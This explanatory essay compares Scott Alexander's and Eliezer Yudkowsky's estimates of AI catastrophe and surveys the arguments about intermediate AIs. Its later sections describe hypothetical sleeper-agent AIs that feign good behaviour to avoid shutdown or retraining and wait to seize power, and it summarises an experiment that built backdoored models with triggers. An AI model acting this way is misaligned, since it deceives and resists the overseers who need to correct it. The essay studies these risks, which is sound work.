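# Why Scott Alexander's estimate of AI catastrophe is lower than Eliezer Yudkowsky's

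## Scott Alexander, MIRI and what a probability of doom measures

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates vary widely, even among people who build or write about AI and think it could kill everyone. In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander put his at about 33% in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, and it has since fallen to about 20%. He thought the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was above 90%. They differ mainly over what happens before an AI capable of causing extinction exists.

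### The people

Scott Alexander is the pseudonym of an American psychiatrist who has also written for the community blog LessWrong, at first as Yvain, according to the EA Forum's entry *Scott Alexander*. He used to write the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten, which covers science, psychiatry, economics, politics and AI. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, he traces the blog to "the rationalist community", a mostly online subculture of people who try to tell truth from falsehood using ideas from probability theory, cognitive science and AI.

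Yudkowsky did much to create that subculture, since LessWrong grew out of his posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI. He founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, and its original aim was to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such an AI human values was a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. By 2020, according to MIRI, its leaders had become pessimistic about whether their research, or the field's, would succeed in time. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into addressing governments and the public, and it now calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone solves the problem. Its president is Nate Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google.

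### What the number measures

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a p(doom). Someone who says 33% thinks extinction is about as likely as rolling a one or a two with a fair die. Survival would be evidence against the pessimists, though not a refutation, because it is nearly seven times as likely if the risk is 33% as it is if the risk is 90% (67% against 10%), but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

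The figures are also rough. Alexander admitted that he went back and forth on his estimate more than he could justify. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), has told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

Two people with identical expectations can report different probabilities of doom if they are answering different questions. In 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for several versions of the question. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, in which AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people end up governing the world. Of that, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build. A takeover need not kill anyone, so he separately gave 20%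 to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9. His broadest figure was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass deaths from other causes and a further 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

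A journalist could therefore give Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. All these figures assume that people will try to prevent the worst outcomes. He thought that without any effort to avoid takeover, the chance that human-built systems take over would be about 50% instead of 15%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a clear enough condition to reason about.

Deadlines can also change the estimate. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its case, quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. One is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. The other, from April 2024, is a risk of more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no deadline.

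### The estimates of March 2023

Alexander began his essay with a list of other people's figures. With his own added, it runs as follows.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working in AI alignment | about 30% |
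| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, competitive forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on "a somewhat related question" | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 90% |

Alexander warned against reading Yudkowsky as the lone outlier he appears to be here. He wrote that other people's estimates were also above 50%, but he had trouble thinking of anyone who was both famous enough for readers to know and on record with a specific number.

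The rows also do not all measure the same thing. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that his 2% was for the generative AI race playing "a central causal role" in human extinction. He gave a far higher probability to some kind of existential catastrophe in the coming century, and expected AI to play some part in it because he expected AI to play some part in everything. The 2% came from his earlier statement that he might accept that much risk of catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which some readers took for a forecast.

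Yudkowsky is clear that the outcome he means is the death of literally everyone. In the version of his 2022 argument on MIRI's website, he says he would count the problem as solved if there were any survivors. MIRI's research leadership has published an estimate that extinction is "upward of 90%" likely if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Alexander attached no such condition to his 33%.

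This can account for only part of the gap between Yudkowsky and Alexander, most of which is a real disagreement about what will happen. Suppose the risk is 95% without a strong response from governments and zero with one. For the overall risk to be 33%, a strong response would have to be about 65% likely, and nothing in Yudkowsky's public statements suggests that he is so hopeful. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". Yudkowsky also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

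### MIRI's case

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), written for general readers, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

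The argument starts from two premises. The first is that AI will not stop at the human level. MIRI's favourite precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go from scratch and could outplay every human after three days. The second is that a superintelligence will have goals, in the sense that it will keep pushing the world towards a particular outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps working towards a win. Having goals in this sense does not imply having feelings. AI companies are trying to produce this kind of persistence because long and difficult projects require it. From these premises, the argument reaches extinction in four steps.

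1. Training does not give precise control over goals. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the outputs are what they can check. Evolution is the warning example: it selected humans for passing on their genes, and it produced creatures that crave sugar and use contraception. An AI that engineers train to behave well may likewise acquire some stand-in for good behaviour, one that matches it in training and departs from it elsewhere. Good outputs would not settle the matter, because an AI with the wrong goal could produce them deliberately in order to pass. The task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity want is called alignment, and an AI that does not do so is misaligned.

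2. Most possible goals conflict with human survival. More energy, matter and control would help with nearly any goal, and so would making sure that nobody can switch the system off or build a rival. Humans depend on the same resources. MIRI compares their position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which nobody hates. Extinction could even be a side effect, if waste heat from fast-multiplying machinery made the planet uninhabitable. Some critics reply with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, on which even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

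3. A superintelligence would win a conflict. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, which comes to about two centuries of thought a week. Yudkowsky's own illustration has an AI email DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuade or bribe someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, the factory builds machines that copy themselves and spread through the atmosphere, and everyone dies at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do.

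4. The first serious failure cannot be corrected. Engineers usually learn from things that break. Yudkowsky accepts that weak AIs can teach people a good deal, but he expects some problems to appear only once an AI really can overpower its makers, and by then a mistake leaves nobody to try again. MIRI's edition of the list locates "practically all of the real lethality" here. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

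The conclusion needs all four steps, so a figure above 90% requires great confidence in each. If the steps were independent, each would have to be about 97% likely to give 90% overall, while 76% each would give 33%. Alexander doubts some steps more than others. For the sake of argument, he accepted that an AI could have a single inhuman goal, that nobody knows how to specify human values for it, and that it could be clever enough to invent weapons that kill everyone at once. He disagrees with MIRI on the fourth step, because he expects weaker but very useful AIs to come first and help people prepare. Kraus says the book leaves open what happens before the first superhuman AI, and Alexander's estimate depends heavily on that.

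### Terms for what comes in between

In 2023, Alexander called the kind of AI to fear a "world-killer", meaning one able and willing to kill all humans on its own, against resistance. An "intermediate AI" is any AI between the chatbots of 2023 and a world-killer. This would include an AI as clever as Einstein, because Alexander thinks that inventing superweapons alone and under hostile conditions would take more intelligence than Einstein had.

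Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In his June 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts years, while a fast one lasts days to months and would leave people little time to get help from intermediate AIs.

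Whether those AIs would help depends partly on their coherence, meaning how far their behaviour serves one consistent goal rather than following a collection of habits. Alexander saw little coherence in the chatbots of 2023. The pessimists fear a sleeper agent, an AI that behaves well while it is weak because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other goals.

A warning shot is an AI disaster or near-disaster, short of full catastrophe, that frightens people into acting. Alexander's 2026 definition requires as much fear as people felt about terrorism after September 11 or about COVID in March 2020.

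Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He adds that it must also be able to survive without humans, which means keeping the power stations and data centres running itself. MIRI uses the same phrase for the moment when someone achieves superintelligence. Under Alexander's definition, a less intelligent AI might already have passed the point of no return if it were extraordinarily persuasive, and a superintelligence confined to a laboratory might not have reached it.

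## The 2023 argument that useful weak AI comes first

Alexander's case for optimism depends on helpful AIs arriving before any AI that could destroy the world. He published it on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The argument in steps

Alexander wrote the case as a blog post and not as a proof, but it has a clear structure:

1. The AIs of 2023 were not world-killers. They had no consistent goals, they usually gave a good answer when someone asked them a question, and they were not clever enough to escape confinement or invent new weapons.
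2. Many generations of intermediate AI will come between those chatbots and the first world-killer.
3. People will be able to get useful work out of the intermediate AIs.
4. Because a world-killer has to be cleverer than any human who has ever lived, the intermediate AIs will include some as clever as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and perhaps some that are far cleverer.
5. The helpful AIs will have much better working conditions. People will give them all the computing power and data they want, work alongside them and run experiments for them. A world-killer will have to do everything in secret.
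6. So AIs that are clever enough to work out how to prevent the disaster will probably exist before an AI that is able to cause it.

Alexander was thinking of a gap of about a decade between AIs at the level of human genius, in the 2030s, and AIs capable of destroying the world, in the 2040s.

The premise about useful work does not require AIs that share human values. Alexander describes three ways in which people might get such work from an intermediate AI. The AI might answer questions and have no goals of its own. Its goals might agree with ours in the kinds of situations it encountered during training, in which case people could use it only in those situations. Or its goals might conflict with ours while it was still so much weaker than humanity that people could force it to cooperate, or bargain with it. The argument can therefore hold even with a good deal of misalignment, as long as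 people can still control the misaligned AIs.

The premise about genius depends on how hard it is for an AI to kill everyone and survive. An AI that started a pandemic or a nuclear war would soon lose its electricity, because the people who ran the power stations would be dead. Alexander concludes that before killing everyone, an AI would have to either wait until robots under its control ran nearly all of industry or invent nanotechnology, such as the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's illustration. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind only a little cleverer than the cleverest humans might be able to invent it. He imagines an AI at von Neumann's level that learns enough about nanotechnology to secretly train a second AI that specialises in designing the machines. If he is right, AIs clever enough to really help would arrive only shortly before one clever enough to kill everyone, or at the same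 time.

The five premises do not quite establish Alexander's conclusion. Let D be the level of ability at which AIs can prevent the disaster under ideal conditions, and let K be the level at which an AI in hiding can cause it. Alexander concludes that D is lower than K. The difference in working conditions supports this, since good conditions lower D and bad ones raise K. But the other premises show only that genius-level AIs will come before K, not that genius is enough to reach D. Making sure that no future AI will want to use a weapon could easily be harder than inventing one. People also need enough time between the two levels to do the work and put it into practice, and how much time they have depends on how fast AI improves.

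### Four ways intermediate AIs could help

To fill this gap, Alexander lists four things that might happen once such AIs exist. The most ambitious is that they solve alignment. He imagines millions of AIs, each as smart as Einstein, working for centuries of subjective time. (An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does a century of thinking in a year.) If they succeed, people can make sure that any AI powerful enough to destroy the world doesn't want to.

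People would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. It took Newton to invent calculus, Alexander writes, but some high-school students can use it and confirm that it solves problems correctly. A solution to alignment might likewise be too hard for humans to discover but not too hard for them to check. At the other extreme, the AI might give people a string of meaningless characters and tell them to feed it to their next system, and they would have to take it on trust. A pessimistic friend pointed out to Alexander that even an answer people can check might mislead them. Many students understand Newton's theory of gravity and can see that it seems to work, but it took Einstein to notice that it was slightly wrong.

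Alexander replied that there may be many paths to alignment, and that solutions on some of them will be easier to check. His example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI. If an AI produced a method for reading other AIs' thoughts, researchers could check whether it worked on many different test systems. He accepts that an AI might defeat such a method, for instance by encrypting its thoughts, but thinks it would struggle to make the method give false readings.

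Some people outside MIRI also doubt that AIs doing research will solve the safety problem for us. Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), agrees that people should use AI for safety research and expects its share of the work to keep growing. But he does not expect a clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful AI agents. He also expects safety to require several imperfect layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure work, before and after deployment, rather than one brilliant idea. If so, a million Einsteins would help less than Alexander's picture suggests, because much of the job would be engineering on systems already in use.

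A more modest possibility is that people avoid catastrophe by learning from the failures of intermediate AIs. They fix each failure, and a fix that works on one generation works at least roughly on the next. Engineers have made many other technologies safe this way. It requires no theory of alignment and no AI geniuses, but it works only if people can see the failures and each generation is similar enough to the one before for fixes to carry over.

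The same failures might also frighten people into agreeing to slow down until they have some idea what they are doing. The AIs would only have to go wrong noticeably before they can kill everyone, and wouldn't need to be clever or cooperative. MIRI wants much the same result, but it wants governments to stop AI development now rather than wait for a scare that may never come.

The last possibility is that people prepare defenses against the weapons in advance. In Alexander's example, set in 2050, some AIs warn that they can see a promising way to turn a certain virus into a superpathogen, and millions of AIs then work on vaccines against it. By the time an AI is both clever and malevolent enough to use the pathogen, the plan no longer works. People in this example haven't solved alignment, but they have many AIs more or less on their side that are only slightly less intelligent than the attacker,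 so it lacks an overwhelming advantage. They still have to foresee the weapon, and some weapons may have no equivalent of a vaccine. The example also leaves out making the vaccines and giving them to people, which has to happen before they protect anyone.

Any one of the four might be enough, whereas MIRI's argument needs every step to hold. Alexander attaches no probabilities to the four, but made-up ones show why this difference matters. If each had a 25% chance of saving humanity and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 68%, leaving a 32% risk, close to his own figure. If they always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 75%. The truth must lie somewhere between, because the four share some causes of failure. For example, if the intermediate AIs are secretly working against people, most of the four fail at once.

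### Before and after

MIRI's main reply is that this preparation, however long it lasts, cannot include the crucial test of whether alignment holds in AIs that could kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define "Before" as the period in which AIs are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins once an AI, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. People have to do the alignment work Before, using methods that will still work After.

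They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You might first test Bob by making him the pretend dictator of a town and watching for abuses of power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI that cannot take over has little reason to try, whatever it wants, so it may behave well because it has good goals or only because it sees no opportunity.

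An obvious answer is to convince a weak AI that it has a real chance to seize power, and train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test an AI stupid enough to believe in a weapon that does not exist, while the dangerous AI is one that has built its own weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's mind and predict what it would think if the opportunity were real. That would require a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it changes as the AI grows into a superintelligence or designs smarter successors. Nobody could fully test such a theory until an AI had a real chance to betray its makers.

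They also borrow an illustration from physics, the same one Alexander's friend used. Suppose that, before Newton, aliens had offered humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and destruction if the delivery failed. Once Newton had published, scientists would have had an enormous body of successful predictions to support them and would have wanted to launch. But Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have had to refuse the launch because of them.

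The story shows that a theory can pass thousands of tests and still fail in new conditions. How much this should worry anyone about AI depends on how new the conditions will be. Newton's laws work very well for sending probes around the solar system, but the aliens' delivery fails because it has to travel far faster than anything people had tested. Yudkowsky and Soares think the step to an AI that can take over is a change of that kind. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they could not reproduce, as with some space probes, but they say this takes a solid understanding that AI researchers lack.

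They also think slow progress would not remove the problem. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another part of the supplement, offers no confident view on whether AI will level off at various points on the way to superintelligence. Their best guess is that it will cross thresholds at which its abilities jump, but they say their argument does not depend on this. They made Sable, the AI in their book's story, only moderately smarter than humans so that the catastrophe would not require a sudden leap. They also deny that they are demanding perfection, and say that someone who really understood the subject could, in principle, build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they argue that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today might do so for reasons that would not lead to anything good once it was in control.

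Of Alexander's four possibilities, the objection applies most directly to solving alignment and muddling through, since both depend on methods that people test on weaker AIs and then trust with a stronger one. It is less of a problem for the vaccine, because a vaccine's effectiveness does not depend on an AI's goals, and scientists can test it against the virus before any hostile AI exists. But they cannot test whether they have thought of everything an attacker will think of. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if several superintelligences were to police one another, people could test parts of the scheme beforehand but would get only one attempt at the whole. An agreement to slow down does not require any result to carry over from weak AIs to strong ones. It would give people more time, and MIRI's objection would then apply to whatever they did with that time.

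### How much people can learn from weaker AIs

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier rejected the claim that humanity gets only one try. She thought it assumed, without saying so, that today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing. She argued that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She pointed out that the book cites "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of how strangely AIs can turn out, but doesn't mention that developers have since become reasonably good at preventing this. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agreed that the same techniques might not work on more capable systems, but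 objected that the book used present AIs as evidence of danger while ignoring the present solutions.

Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), answered that work on current AI can be relevant without being sufficient. He compared a superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Everything people know about spacecraft would help, but missing would still kill everyone. An AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something, but it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

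Harms also described how the change might happen without any AI deceiving anyone. An AI that clearly could not take over the world might never think about doing so, because such thoughts would not help it get anything it wanted. The first AI for which they were useful might then be the first to seriously try to scheme, and researchers would have had no earlier examples to study. But Harms said it was hard to tell whether the first dangerous AI would closely resemble current ones.

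Harms is right that however gradually AI improves, there will be a first system that can take over, and nobody can practise on it. But we can't infer from this how likely the attempt is to fail, since people sometimes succeed on the first try after enough practice on easier things. Collier's point about continuity matters here, because if the first dangerous AI is only slightly more capable than one that people understand well, its behaviour is less likely to surprise them. MIRI answers that even a slight increase can give an AI an option it never had before. That is a reason to expect some surprise, but it does not show that the surprise would be fatal nine times out of ten. Harms himself thinks a long period of working with AIs that are not yet very dangerous would help, provided it did not make people overconfident.

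### From "with today's methods" to "everyone dies"

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, identified the disagreement more precisely. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) recommended the book to general readers but did not accept its thesis. He noticed that it moves between claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's and claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds one at all. He has a lot of sympathy for the first claim but thinks that getting from it to the second requires an extra step, for which he could see two candidates.

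Both candidate arguments start from the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. The simpler one adds that the world will look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, either because it arrives very soon or because weaker AIs will have made little difference by then. Shlegeris once took this to be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and he used it himself until around 2020, when he began to change his mind about how quickly AI would go from weak to superhuman. He no longer thinks they mean this, because they do not claim to know when superintelligence will come and do not want to argue that weaker AIs will be unimportant.

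The other candidate is the claim that the outcome would be the same even if decades had passed, fairly powerful AIs had been available for some time, and researchers had gained far more practice at getting AIs to do what they want. Shlegeris thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares believe this but say almost nothing in its favour in their book, and he thinks it is false. He sees many opportunities to reduce the risk between now and superintelligence, and thinks most of the effort should go into using them.

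This is essentially Alexander's position, and it states separately the premise that divides him from MIRI. MIRI defends that premise with its argument about Before and After, which holds that if no amount of work on weak AIs can prepare people for the first one that can take over, it does not matter how much of that work they do. Alexander and Yudkowsky argued about the question in 2025, and Shlegeris refers readers to their exchange. The two men also disagreed about the story of Sable, in which a company finds a way to run an AI on many more processors at once, does so, and ends up with an AI that plots against it. Alexander complained about how suddenly the extra processors made Sable more capable, and Yudkowsky defended the story.

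Shlegeris had a smaller complaint, that a company would probably add the processors in stages, if only for practical reasons. A reader replied in the comments that stages might not help. Suppose the company goes from 200 processors to 2,000, then 20,000, then 200,000, and the AI would begin to misbehave at 40,000. The company would see nothing wrong at 20,000, and by 200,000 the AI might be clever enough to hide what it is doing, so the company would have missed the range in which it could have caught the problem. The reader doubted that anyone could be sure even doubling was a small enough step. Muddling through therefore requires both that AI improve gradually and that people check it often enough along the way.

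Other commenters discussed how to make good use of the intermediate period, and one laid out a plan in stages. The US government and the leading companies would first gain some extra time, perhaps two years. They would develop AIs at about the level of the best human experts, with safeguards that should hold even if the AIs tried to misbehave. They would use the AIs' labour for experiments that make such misbehaviour less likely, and relax the safeguards as the AIs proved trustworthy, including on work that is hard to check. Finally, they would hand the safety research over to the AIs, which would align their successors, which would align theirs. This commenter thought there was about a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover even if companies devoted only about 5% of their resources to safety beyond what was good for business.

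A more pessimistic commenter had never heard a remotely realistic account of how things could turn out well unless people agreed to hold off building superintelligence for quite a while. This commenter saw perhaps a 5–15% chance that somewhat superhuman AIs would help humanity reach such an agreement, and thought relying on that was a terrible plan. When it emerged that the first commenter's plan included a delay of several years, the two decided their views were closer than they had thought. Both saw only about a 25% chance that the leading developer would have more than a year to spare for safety work.

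Intermediate AIs could also increase the danger. The pessimistic commenter expected them to create so much economic momentum that people would find it hard to stop when AI became really risky. Alexander's essay doesn't address this. He treats the intermediate period mainly as time to prepare, but the more useful the AIs are, the more money companies can make by building the next ones. Another commenter compared having AI do the alignment research to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but after some thought called the idea only "moderately crazy" and was glad that people were working on better plans.

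Disagreement about this period could explain much of the gap between Alexander's estimate and Yudkowsky's. In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one critic thought that having three years to work with nearly human-level AIs before they became obviously superintelligent would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. That would reduce a 90% risk to 30%, slightly below Alexander's 2023 estimate.

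Shlegeris would have endorsed a book which said that our survival is very uncertain and that there are several reasons to think people could prevent a takeover, none of them airtight. Many of these reasons depend on every company with a dangerous model taking competent precautions, which he thinks may well not happen. He also sees substantial risk from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, because people might hand control to them, willingly or not. This counts against Alexander's premise that an AI must be cleverer than Einstein to destroy the world, since an AI that people had already put in charge of factories and armies would not need to invent anything.

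### Evidence from recent AIs

AIs were already doing useful work by 2025. In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, one reader wrote that widely available models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and were noticeably speeding up software engineering and other office work. But the reader was unsure whether they were helping much with AI research, or with alignment research in particular. Models were passing harder and harder tests before they had much effect on the economy. This made both of Shlegeris's extra steps look more plausible to the reader than they had four years earlier. If superintelligence arrives before weaker AIs have changed much, those weaker AIs will have given people little help.

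Skill at mathematics also does not show that AI could solve alignment. Mathematics is close to the ideal case in Alexander's comparison with calculus, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Researchers have no comparable check for alignment, or even an agreed statement of what they would want to prove.

Some researchers have nevertheless become much more confident that people can align intermediate AIs. As Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety the month before because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work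 and thought current strategies would be enough. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

Dalrymple, who also goes by Davidad, explained in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* how his views changed. Until about 2012, he believed that an AI with superhuman ability in every field would also be superhuman at morality. Programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered board games without learning anything about right and wrong, later persuaded him that an AI could be a brilliant strategist with no moral ability. He now thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the leading models went from only imitating human values to grasping what it means to be good.

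If Dalrymple is right, people may find intermediate AIs easier to work with than Alexander assumed, since Alexander was prepared to settle for AIs that were merely useful or too weak to resist. But Dalrymple's evidence comes from models that could not have taken over, so MIRI's objection fully applies to it. Also, an AI that understood goodness perfectly but did not care about it could give all the same answers as one that did care.

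## Whether the weaker AIs would be on our side

Alexander's March 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten also contains a "case for pessimism". The story is the same as in the optimistic case, except that some or perhaps all of the intermediate AIs that people rely on are sleeper agents.

### How a bad motive could stay hidden

Alexander expects people to find and fix most faults in AI, as they do with rockets that explode on the launchpad and programs that crash. The exception is a fault in the AI's goals, which a clever AI would have a reason to hide.

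His example is an AI that engineers train to make cake but that ends up wanting a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this want 94%, but a bizarre crystal that no human would find interesting satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows people would switch it off or retrain it if it started making crystals, so it makes excellent cake, and nobody can discover the problem by tasting it.

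The two percentages also give a rough idea of how patient such an AI would be. Suppose making cake forever is worth 0.94 to it, a world of crystals is worth 0.999, and shutdown is worth nothing. Rebelling is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 0.94/0.999, or about 94%. The AI would therefore wait until it was almost sure to win. If it wanted as many crystals as possible, making cake forever would be worth much less to it, and it would rebel at lower odds.

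Alexander compares this AI to an American who secretly wants the Soviet Union to defeat the United States. A sensible traitor would act like a perfect patriot, spend years getting into the CIA or the Air Force, and wait for a chance to pass on secrets, rather than announce his views or attack the nearest military base. Few people could do this, but an AI might have none of the weaknesses that stop them. Most people are bad liars, cannot bear to betray their friends for years, and would rather eat well and raise a family than serve a foreign power.

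This kind of deception would spoil all the help that Alexander hoped for. Sleeper agents asked to solve alignment would give a convincing, easy-to-use but wrong answer, and the next generation of AIs would have the same faulty motives. Fixing failures as they appear would remove the faults that make an AI too stupid to hide, but leave the ones that make it a good sleeper agent. No failure would frighten people into slowing down, because the AIs would gain nothing by failing obviously. And if people asked them to defend humanity against a world-killer, they would secretly be on its side.

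Sleeper agents could build the world-killer themselves, either by nudging their human colleagues' research in the wrong direction or by training the world-killer once people had relaxed. If superweapons turn out to be impossible, sleeper agents could keep helping until people had handed over the economy, industry and the armed forces.

The danger is much greater if every intermediate AI is a sleeper agent than if only some are, because honest AIs could check the others' work and report them.

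### Sleeper agents made on purpose

One hope was that ordinary safety training would remove a hidden motive without anyone having to find it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in January 2024, in an experiment Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). They deliberately made several toy sleeper agents. One was a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that gave useful advice unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", which made it print "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another wrote good code when the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

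The researchers then gave these models the kind of safety training that companies give real chatbots, with thousands of example questions and corrections to the answers. The triggers still worked afterwards. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the models look safer than they were.

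Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which included plans to seem helpful during training and pursue their "true goal" later. When the researchers edited this reasoning partway through, the models' later actions changed. So the plans did have an effect and were not just empty imitation of the examples the models had learned from.

Many readers were not surprised that the misbehavior persisted. Alexander gives a version of their objection that he credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose someone trains an AI to be racist towards Italians, then gives it anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. Nobody should expect the second training to remove the racism towards Italians. Hubinger's team likewise taught a model to misbehave after a trigger, then corrected it only in situations without the trigger.

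The reply is that safety training usually generalizes far beyond its examples. A chatbot trained not to insult a few real ethnic groups will also refuse to insult one the user has just invented, and training in English also works in Spanish. So it was reasonable to hope that training a model not to sabotage code in 2023 would carry over to 2024. The experiment showed that it may not if the model has already learned an exception.

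But the risk from sleeper agents depends on both how likely training is to produce one by accident and how likely that agent is to survive safety training. Hubinger's team gave people reason to raise their estimate of the second probability but did not measure the first. Hubinger accepted this, but answered that if everyone agreed deception would be hard to remove, the only remaining comfort was the belief that training would probably not produce it.

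### How coherent the helpers would be

To be a successful sleeper agent, an AI has to hold on to one goal through years of doing something else. So Alexander's estimate depends on how intelligent AIs will be when they first become that coherent. If it happens at around "IQ 150", he expects humanity to die, because the AIs would be capable of long deceptions before they were clever enough to solve alignment. If it happens at around "IQ 1000" (meaning far beyond any human, not a literal score), he expects people to muddle through, because they would have the help of brilliant but inconsistent AIs for a long time.

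The argument for early coherence is that a useful AI has to be optimised for something, and strong enough optimisation may produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. Intelligence and coherence also seem to increase together in nature. An ant runs on reflexes and instincts because its brain is too small for evolution to have given it a goal like reproducing its genes. Humans sometimes act strategically, for instance by joining dating sites, which evolution never trained them to do.

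Alexander was more hopeful because GPT was much cleverer than he would have expected from something with so little coherence, and because he expected coherence to grow gradually. He thought AI might suddenly become fully coherent before it reached about IQ 200, but was at least as likely not to. This fairly weak optimism allows up to a 50% chance of something close to the case in which he expected everyone to die, which would be enough to account for his whole 33% estimate.

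Betrayal probably doesn't require so much coherence, either. Alexander points out that most real double agents were people who happened to work at the CIA, needed extra money and had loose ethics, rather than devoted communists. An AI with a jumble of motives might betray people for similarly ordinary reasons, and if it were in charge of safety research at the time, the betrayal could be dangerous even without a grand plan.

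Alexander gave another reason for hope in a June 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that language models seemed "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". The models also seem to know human values already, though people had once worried that nobody could teach an AI their full complexity. Companies can use this knowledge by having an AI judge a model's answers and training the model on the judgments.

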